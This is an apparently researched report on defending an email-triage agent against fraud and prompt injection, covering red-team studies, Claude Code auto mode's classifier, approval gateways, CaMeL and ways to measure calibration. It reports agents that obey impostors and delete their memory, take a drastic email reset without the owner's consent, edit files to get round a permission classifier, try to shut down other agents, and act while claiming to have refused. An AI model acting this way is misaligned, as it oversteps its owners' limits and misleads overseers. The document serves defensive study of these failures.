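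One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking to the agent, it noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. Judging by the name and tone, the agent accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave away administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so that it can check the sender's ID in every channel.

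In another test, a researcher posing as Andy, the owner of two agents, emailed them to warn that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly suspected a trick. They then messaged the Discord account to ask whether it was genuine, and its user said it was. An impostor would have given the same answer, so the reply was worthless as evidence. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as reassurance, although both were relying on the same Discord account.

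Replying to the label supplier's email to confirm new bank details would be the same mistake. The Discord agents also rejected every other proof of identity the sender offered, because the sender had chosen it. That was sensible, but it would have left a real owner who had lost the account with no way to get back in, so an owner has to agree on a second channel before anything goes wrong.

An agent should confirm a drastic step with someone who has the authority to approve it. In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to delete an email. The agent had no tool for that, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. It recognised that this was drastic, but it asked the researcher to confirm, not the owner, and went ahead. The owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still on the provider's server.

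Another agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email but, when asked for the full email, sent it with the number included. Although the requests were worded differently, granting either one would disclose the number.

Instructions can also change after an agent has accepted them. One agent wrote a set of rules with a researcher and saved a link to the document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave unusually. The agent obeyed and tried to get other agents to shut down. A company should therefore give a saved document no more authority than the least trusted person who can edit it.

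Shapira and colleagues looked for single examples of failure, so they report no failure rates. The agents also resisted many attacks. One agent dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags, and several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, a widely used product, applies rules about authority and effect in its auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that only read or search run freely, as do narrow commands the user has allowed, such as code formatters. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is also a language model.

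The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it to approve something, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a website for "validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier sees that the agent is trying to send passwords to a stranger and that the user never asked for it. But without the hidden content, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether it looked up the job's number or made it up.

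The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, and misses on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
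|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The result comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark from the user as permission.

The second stage prevents interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through, so whether to use it depends on how much harm each does. Suppose the supplier agent had the error rates for real actions on 1,000 requests to change bank details, 20 of them fraudulent, and escalated whatever it flagged to a perfect reviewer. The first stage alone would cost the company about $500 in checks and $2,600 in missed frauds, compared with about $100 and $6,800 for both stages, so the company should leave out the second. A coding agent is different,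 because it takes many harmless actions for every dangerous one and can usually find another route when the classifier blocks it.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That stops an agent from trying endlessly, but the user may be no more careful than the paid testers who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic had made the rules stricter by August 2026. The classifier is now meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A language model still applies these rules and can make mistakes, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

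### When nobody has stated the limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people have similar jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the benchmark's answer key allowed. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%.

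Part of the problem was that the classifier doesn't check file edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead. The edit had the same effect as the command, but auto mode treated it as a routine change to a document. An inbox agent could do the same if the company kept its suppliers' account numbers in a spreadsheet the agent was free to edit. A rule about effects therefore has to cover every way the agent could produce them.

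Even among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic took its cases from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

A later study suggests that the errors came more from the requests than from the classifier. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on two competing products, Codex and Qwen Code. The products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the answer key might limit a clean-up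 to the user's own files when the user had never mentioned that limit.

Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of what the agent could change and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarm rates fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. Stronger models had not produced a similar improvement. They left misses about the same or higher for two products, and reduced them for the third only because the stronger model refused to answer, which the product treats as a block.

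Showing the checkers the agent's tool outputs also didn't reduce misses overall while the limits were unstated. Once the limits were stated, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% in a separate comparison of several models, because a checker could now look up who owned each job. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action.

Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so the statements were more complete than a real owner's instructions usually are. All the requests were honest, so the results don't show how well a stated limit holds against an attacker. But the results do give the owner of the supplier agent an easy first step, which is to state a specific limit. "Suppliers may move a delivery by up to two days" is much easier to apply than "help suppliers with deliveries".

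Even with clear limits, Codex's checker still approved some forbidden actions whose effects it judged to be small. The checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run, it rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, nearly always on the stated grounds that the action was small, limited or reversible. The cost rule also accepts a greater chance of error when the stakes are low, but only for requests that are probably legitimate. A small effect is no reason to allow an action that the checker has already identified as forbidden by the user.

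### Showing the reviewer the real action

When an agent asks for approval, the reviewer usually approves the agent's description of what it wants to do. A compromised agent can describe one action and carry out another. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested a design that ties the approval to the effect. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a customer enters to approve a payment must be linked to the amount and payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

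In one design, the agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway converts the call into a standard form and uses it to build a card listing every recipient, account and amount. It puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted. The reviewer approves the card on a phone, which signs a digital fingerprint of that exact call. The gateway then executes the call it has stored, so any different details the agent sends after the approval have no effect.

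That last step matters because many existing tools lack it. The researchers tested eight approval mechanisms in software for building agents, and in four of them the action could still change after a person approved it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds an attacker as a hidden recipient. The agent's description mentions only the boss, while the card lists both recipients. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as automated approvers, and all 15 approved the description but refused the card.

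Across 23 such attacks, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with none with the description. Most of these refusals of harmless requests occurred because the test used placeholder text in place of real reports, and the models refused to let the agent send a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

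No people took part, so the results don't show how often a bookkeeper would spot a hidden recipient. A simulation suggests that this would depend on what the reviewer reads. When the agent lied about its action, a simulated reviewer who compared the card with the task let through 3% of attacks. With only the agent's description, 54% got through. A simulated reviewer who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let through 54% even with the card, but 5% when the explanation was removed. The language models did about equally well with and without the explanation, but leaving it out may be safer for a busy person.

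For the label supplier, the card should show the old account, the new account and the fact that the company has never paid the new one. This protects the bookkeeper from an agent that misdescribes its action. The card can't show who owns the new account, so only the phone call protects against a thief posing as the supplier.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

These checks take effect after an injected instruction has influenced the agent, but laboratories also try to prevent that influence. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code reads a file or web page in auto mode, a scanner looks for attempts to take over the agent and, if it finds one, adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and go by what the user asked for. This works only if the scanner recognises the attempt and the agent follows the warning. Shapira and colleagues argue that no warning can be fully reliable,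 because a language model receives instructions and data as the same stream of tokens.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, splits planning and reading untrusted text between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one model that plans the steps and never receives what the tools return, and a second that reads the untrusted text but makes no decisions. CaMeL also checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with merely restricting the agent to certain tools. Under tool restrictions alone, an agent allowed to send email can still leak data in a plausible message.

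Suppose the owner asks the supplier agent to answer questions about orders. The first model plans to find the order number in the email, look up the order, and reply to the address on file. The second model reads the email and returns the order number. A hidden instruction to forward an invoice has no effect, because the plan contains no forwarding step.

A sender can still supply false data. If a plan copies an account number from an email into the supplier's payment record, a forged number will get there without any prompt injection. The company needs a rule that the bookkeeper must confirm any account number from an email before it enters the payment record.

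The sender can also influence which planned step the agent takes next, although untrusted data can't add a new step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. Triage consists largely of choosing between branches, since a message's content determines whether the agent treats it as an order query or a change of bank details. Each branch therefore has to be safe even when a hostile sender chooses it.

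Meta's Rule of Two, a simpler guideline from 2025, says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. The supplier agent has all three. Its owner could require a person to approve each outgoing action, as the cautious owner in *Agentic Email* did by having the agent only draft replies. Or the owner could hide all records from the agent while it reads strangers' mail, but then it couldn't answer a question about an order.

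### What the policy costs and what still gets through

Calls about bank details cost only $300 a year, at $15 each for 20 calls. Making the same call before answering each of 5,000 order queries would cost $75,000, far more than wrong answers to those queries could.

The greater drawback is with requests that nobody planned for. A new supplier has no phone number on file, so the company has to verify one some other way before the policy can work. A planner that can't read the message can't work out a sensible response to an unusual one, so the agent has to escalate it even if the answer is obvious. Somebody also has to write the permissions and keep them up to date. If the label supplier's only contact retires and nobody updates the record, a legitimate change of bank details may wait for weeks.

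Checks on identity and authority also fail when an attacker takes over an account that has real authority. Phoning the supplier guards against a hijacked supplier mailbox, but a thief who controls the owner's account can instruct the agent directly. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode and found that it allowed every action presented to it when the instruction appeared in the user's own input. The classifier is designed to work this way, because it treats the user's messages as the source of permission. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a second person's approval for payments, or an approval signed on a separate phone, so that one stolen password isn't enough.

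A permitted action can still do harm. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. A fraudster can also get around a limit on single payments by splitting one large payment into many small ones. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, this worked every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when the gateway also capped the number and total value of actions within ten minutes.

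Many such policies would also let an agent forward the invoices sent in the October campaign, because forwarding is often permitted and the destination looks internal. To stop this, the company has to treat anything that enters the payment queue as the start of a payment, and have the agent match each invoice to a purchase order before forwarding it.

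## Measuring whether triage is calibrated

After a company has set its thresholds, briefed its reviewer and written a policy, it still needs to know whether the agent sorts mail well. Accuracy, the share of messages on which the agent took the right course, can be very misleading because one triage mistake can cost $1 and another $2,000.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a large company's agent receives 1,000 messages about bank details. Of these, 700 are genuine requests, 20 are frauds, and 280 are messages that need no action, such as advertisements from banks. The agent should act on the genuine requests, escalate the frauds and ignore the rest. We use the earlier costs for bank details and again assume a perfect bookkeeper. We also assume that replying to an advertisement wastes $1 and that ignoring a fraud costs $10 on average.

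A careful agent might produce these results, with each cell showing the number of messages and the cost of each:

| True type | Act | Escalate | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine request | 665 × $0 | 35 × $5 | 0 × $50 |
| Fraud | 1 × $2,000 | 19 × $5 | 0 × $10 |
| Needs no action | 5 × $1 | 9 × $5 | 266 × $0 |

A hasty agent might produce these:

| True type | Act | Escalate | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
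| Genuine request | 680 × $0 | 5 × $5 | 15 × $50 |
| Fraud | 12 × $2,000 | 6 × $5 | 2 × $10 |
| Needs no action | 10 × $1 | 6 × $5 | 264 × $0 |

Both agents took the right course on 950 of the 1,000 messages, so both are 95% accurate. The careful agent cost the company $2,320 and the hasty one $24,865. Sending every message to the bookkeeper would have cost $5,000, so the company would have been better off with no agent than with the hasty one.

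The same reversal can occur with real mail. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared several systems on 231 emails from one person's inbox. Each system could draft a reply, create a task, ignore the email or leave it in the inbox. The most accurate was a simple statistical classifier trained on about 200 of the owner's labels. But it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task (18%), while Gemma 4 26B, a language model with no training on that inbox, ignored only three (4%). Gemma produced more clutter, however. It created 19 useless tasks, against the classifier's two, and left 40 pieces of junk in the inbox, against four.

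Lucca assigned a penalty to each kind of error: 1 for a useless task, 0.5 for a useless draft, 1 for junk left in the inbox, and c for a needed email that the system ignored. The classifier had the lower total penalty when c was below 6.7, and Gemma had the lower total above that. The sample was large enough to show that the most accurate system is not necessarily the one an owner should choose, but too small to show which of the two was better at c = 10, where chance could explain the differences among the leading systems.

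### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

An agent's total cost doesn't show what is wrong with it. The agent may rank messages badly, giving some frauds higher scores than genuine requests. It may be badly calibrated, so that only 95% of the messages it scores at 99% are genuine. Or its scores may be fine but its thresholds set in the wrong place.

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine request scores higher than a randomly chosen fraudulent one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Poor ranking is the hardest fault to fix, because the agent needs a better model or better evidence. An owner can often fix calibration by adjusting the scores to match past results, and a bad threshold by moving it.

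Lucca's classifier shows that calibration is separate from both accuracy and the number of needed emails a system ignores. It was the most accurate system at sorting emails by type, but it was very badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 32% when it was right 79% of the time. Moving the threshold for ignoring an email reduced the number of needed emails it ignored from 12 to seven without changing its calibration.

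The opposite case is an agent that gives every request a 98% chance of being genuine, which is the base rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Since 98% lies between the thresholds of 10% and 99.75%, the agent escalates all 1,000 requests at a cost of $5,000, as if the company had no agent. Changing the thresholds can't make it useful, because it would still treat every request the same way. For example, lowering the upper threshold to 97% would make it act on all 1,000 requests, including 20 frauds that cost $40,000.

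A model can also estimate its overall success rate accurately and still misjudge individual cases. Yang and colleagues trained one model to predict which mathematics problems it could solve. It predicted that it could solve 82.4% of them and solved 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its predictions about individual problems were correct. If it had predicted that it could solve every problem, it would have been correct 81.8% of the time.

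### What the summary figures hide

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. The owner sorts the agent's decisions into groups with similar stated probabilities, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |stated_b − observed_b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in group b, and n is the total. Suppose an agent gives 900 of 1,000 requests a 99.9% chance of being genuine and the other 100 a 90% chance. In fact, 891 of the larger group (99%) and 89 of the smaller group (89%) are genuine. The gaps are 0.9 and 1 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.91 points, which looks excellent. But the agent acts on all 900 requests in the larger group, because 99.9% is above the threshold of 99.75%. The nine frauds among them cost $18,000, while checking the whole group would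 have cost $4,500.

ECE therefore hides small errors near a threshold, where they can matter most. It also hides poor ranking, since the agent that knows only the base rate has an ECE of zero. The result depends on how the owner groups the messages, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. An owner should at least calculate the gap separately for the messages just above each threshold.

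The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reflects both ranking and accuracy, and lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts far too much weight on the agent's most confident errors. At low coverage the agent has accepted very few messages, so one error makes the error rate very high.

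Their replacement, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the accepted errors by all the messages instead of only the accepted ones. The difference is easy to see with ten messages and one error. The position in this table is the error's place when the messages run from most to least confident:

| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.293 | 0.10 |
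| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10th | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error down one place always improves AUGRC by 0.01, but it improves AURC by 0.1 at the top of the list and by about 0.01 at the bottom. AUGRC also has a plain meaning. It is the probability that two messages drawn at random are both errors, or that one is an error and the agent was more confident about it than about the other.

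The choice of measure affects which method looks best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. In one comparison, a method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC, largely because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the confident errors were on images with ambiguous or wrong labels, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

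A company worried about fraud might want confident errors to count for more, but its own costs should determine how much more. AURC's weights come only from dividing by the number of accepted requests, which shrinks as coverage falls. AUGRC is also limited because it averages over every level of coverage, including levels the company would never use, and its basic form counts a wrong carton number and a stolen payment equally.

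In Turan's tests of a guard for coding agents, the AURC was 0.373 with one language model as the scorer and 0.351 with a stronger one. A reader can't tell from either figure that the guard had to escalate nearly everything to be safe. The difference between the scorers is also small enough that it could be due to reviewers disagreeing about the labels.

### Misses at a fixed escalation budget

The most useful single figure for an inbox agent is the miss rate at a fixed escalation budget. The owner decides how many messages the bookkeeper can check, lets the agent escalate that many, and measures the share of fraudulent messages the agent still acts on alone.

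Suppose two agents each use their full budget of 50 escalations on the same 1,000 messages, 20 of which are frauds. The first agent escalates 18 of the frauds and acts on the other two, a miss rate of 10%. The second escalates only 12 and acts on eight, a miss rate of 40%. Both use $250 of the bookkeeper's time, but the missed frauds cost $4,000 with the first agent and $16,000 with the second.

An agent can't improve its score on this measure by escalating more, because every agent has the same budget. The score doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, only on whether the agent escalates the right messages. It also counts the most harmful kind of mistake, and the owner can easily convert it into money.

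Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, developed related measures for online comments, where human moderators can review only a fixed share. They call the share of reviewed comments that the model would have judged wrongly its review efficiency. If the moderators make no mistakes, then

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

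A model that is 98% accurate alone reaches 99% combined accuracy when moderators review 5% of comments and correct the model on 20% of those (a review efficiency of 20%). Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, was a poor guide to how well the model and moderators did together. They warn that combined accuracy can look too good when bad cases are rare. In their collection of news-site comments, about 2.5% were toxic, so a model that approved everything would be 97.5% accurate. The miss rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only from the bad cases.

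A miss rate based on only a few frauds is imprecise. If an agent misses 2 of 20 frauds, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%. The miss rate also covers only the agent's performance. If the agent escalates the other 18 frauds and the bookkeeper stops 76% of them, about 14 are stopped, so the company misses about 32% of the frauds rather than 10%. An agent could also lower its miss rate by ignoring every message that looks slightly odd, so the owner has to measure wrongly ignored messages too.

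### Auditing the messages nobody read

Wrongly ignored messages are difficult to measure because nobody learns whether an ignored message needed a response. A supplier whose request was ignored may write again or take its business elsewhere, and the agent's records show neither the request nor the lost business as a mistake.

An agent's own records can't show whether its triage is calibrated. In the inbox Lucca studied, the stored label for each email's type came from keyword rules and an earlier language model. Only 28% of these labels matched a person's. Labeling every email an "update", the most common type, would have matched 57% of the time. The inbox had been in daily use, but nobody had noticed the errors because nobody had checked the labels.

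The remedy is an audit in which a person reads a random sample of the ignored messages without seeing the agent's verdict. Suppose the agent ignored 5,000 messages last quarter, and the bookkeeper reads 300 of them and finds no genuine requests. The true share of genuine requests, p, could still be above zero. The chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the agent therefore lost at most about 50 requests among the 5,000, or $2,500 at $50 each.

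(A quick way to get this figure is to divide 3 by the number of messages checked, which works whenever the sample contains no errors.)

Reducing the limit from 50 lost requests to ten would take a sample of about 1,300. It is often better to check more of the messages that could do the most harm if ignored. Suppose 500 of the ignored messages mention payments or fraud, and the bookkeeper reads 200 of those and 100 of the other 4,500. If none is genuine, at most about five genuine requests remain in the payment group, while the limit for the rest rises to about 130. This is worthwhile if a lost fraud warning costs $2,000 and a lost question about cartons costs $10.

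Within each group, the bookkeeper must choose the messages at random. Checking only suspicious messages finds mistakes faster but doesn't show how common they are. Lucca chose many of the emails in a later batch because the models disagreed or seemed likely to be wrong, and so kept that batch separate.

People may also disagree about what the agent should have done. Two people relabelled 60 of Lucca's emails without seeing the existing labels. Their labels mostly matched the existing ones on each email's type, but matched little better than chance on whether it needed a reply. A company should therefore write down what counts as a genuine request before the audit starts.

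The same method works for messages the agent acted on. The company can phone a random sample of suppliers and ask whether they sent the requests. But an audit covers only last quarter's mail, so its results may not hold if fraudsters write something new.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or can find out how the defence behaves, tries an attack, sees what happens and revises it. Adaptive tests are much closer to what a determined fraudster does.

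*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that rely on careful prompting let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

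Nasr and colleagues ran an attack competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively broke every one, while an automated search broke 69%. Not every participant necessarily succeeded, but a defence open to hundreds of inventive people has to withstand the best of them.

These attackers had a lot of computing power and sometimes saw information that an email sender wouldn't, such as a filter's confidence score. The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a small number of attempts and learned only whether each one worked, as a fraudster might by watching for a payment. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions, had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers with more information succeeded 71% of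 the time against the same filter, although the models and tasks also differed.

On the GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker made progress against all of them except Progent, which limits the tools an agent can call. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user had let the content determine which action to take. An inbox agent often works this way, since its owner can't list in advance what each email will ask for. Both findings support stating specific limits on what a sender's message can make the agent do.

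The results of an adaptive test should include how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company could give a tester its full policy and a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts, then judge the agent by the tester's best attack rather than the average one. Even if this tester finds no successful attack, another attacker might.

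### Two outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode against prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic, trying each one ten times. A successful attack could have leaked private data or caused financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

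How much this rules out depends on how independent the ten runs of each scenario are. If all 720 runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/720, or 0.4%. If a scenario that fails once will always fail, the other nine runs add no information, and the bound is about 3/72, or 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. Neither bound covers kinds of attack not included in the 72 scenarios.

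The attackers had also developed their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test measured whether those attacks carried over to newer models. It did not measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the newer models or to auto mode.

The test also doesn't show how much auto mode contributed. With auto mode's checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, which is about two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. Even if auto mode had no effect, a repeat of the test would produce no successes about one time in seven. The scenarios can work, though, since 19% of them succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with full access in Codex, a competing product, and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's own automatic review.

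In a different test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past the classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

On that held-out set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the held-out result is better evidence. If the held-out miss rate also began at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%.

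Retesting on unseen attacks showed that Anthropic had done more than block the examples it was given. But the test included only attacks, so a classifier that had simply become stricter would also have scored better. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

### What agent benchmarks score

Most benchmarks measure only part of triage. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection with 97 user tasks in settings such as email and banking, and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. It reports how many tasks the agent completes without attacks, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. It gives no credit for asking a person, so an agent that escalates a doubtful payment fails the task even though it resisted the attack.

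Putting off vague requests can make an agent look more resistant to deception than it is. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under the default prompt, but the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. This helped them measure resistance to injection, but it removed the behaviour a company would want to measure for triage.

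*ClawSafety* has 120 attack cases set in realistic workplaces and counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the harmful action. Across five models running on OpenClaw, success rates ranged from 40% to 75% overall and from 45% to 75% for attacks that arrived by email. Email attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 45% of the time on OpenClaw and 62.5% on another framework, Nanobot, so a company should test its chosen model and framework together. An agent that ignored every email would resist all the email attacks, so the attack success rate alone can't show whether an agent is useful.

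*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by testing in pairs. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it shouldn't, for example because two records conflict. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should carry out and 59% of those they shouldn't.

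Liu and colleagues checked the agents' actions as well as their replies and found that in 2.6% of the cases where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused. A company that scored only its agent's written replies would count those cases as successes. The benchmark has no tasks with a hostile sender, and it treats stopping silently as a failure, which is sensible when a user has asked for something but means an agent never gets credit for ignoring a message.

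Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench and the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also cover acting and asking but not ignoring. Litvak's phishing benchmark has no option to escalate. *EmailBench* (2026) grades office tasks such as sorting mail into folders. According to its paper, the automatic checks for one inbox clean-up couldn't establish that the agent had completed the triage.

Two small tests include all three courses of action. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives an agent 20 messages, each with a correct action: draft a reply, forward it to the user, archive it or flag it as urgent. The test checks whether an agent with a bad incentive will hide complaints, so the threat is the agent rather than the senders.

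Lucca's study comes closest to the cost table. In one variant, the system flags an email to the owner when its labels conflict, for example when it labels an email as both junk and needing a reply. For the classifier with the adjusted threshold, this reduced the total cost from 109.5 to 82.5, with a missed email counted as 10 and a flag as 0.5. Treating these emails as needing a reply, without asking the owner, did about as well, at 81.5. The study covers one person's inbox and includes no deliberate attacks.

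| Test | Credits escalating | Credits ignoring | Hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| *ClawSafety* | No | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Trinh and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Litvak | No | Blocking only | Yes |
| *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lucca | In one variant | Yes | No |

None of these tests scores all three courses on mail that includes hostile senders. A company can build a modest test that does. It could have two people label each message from a month of its own mail, then add attacks written by a tester who knows the policy. It could then fill in the cost table, using the bookkeeper's real daily limit as the budget. It should keep the results for ordinary mail and attacks separate, because the tester chooses how many attacks to add.
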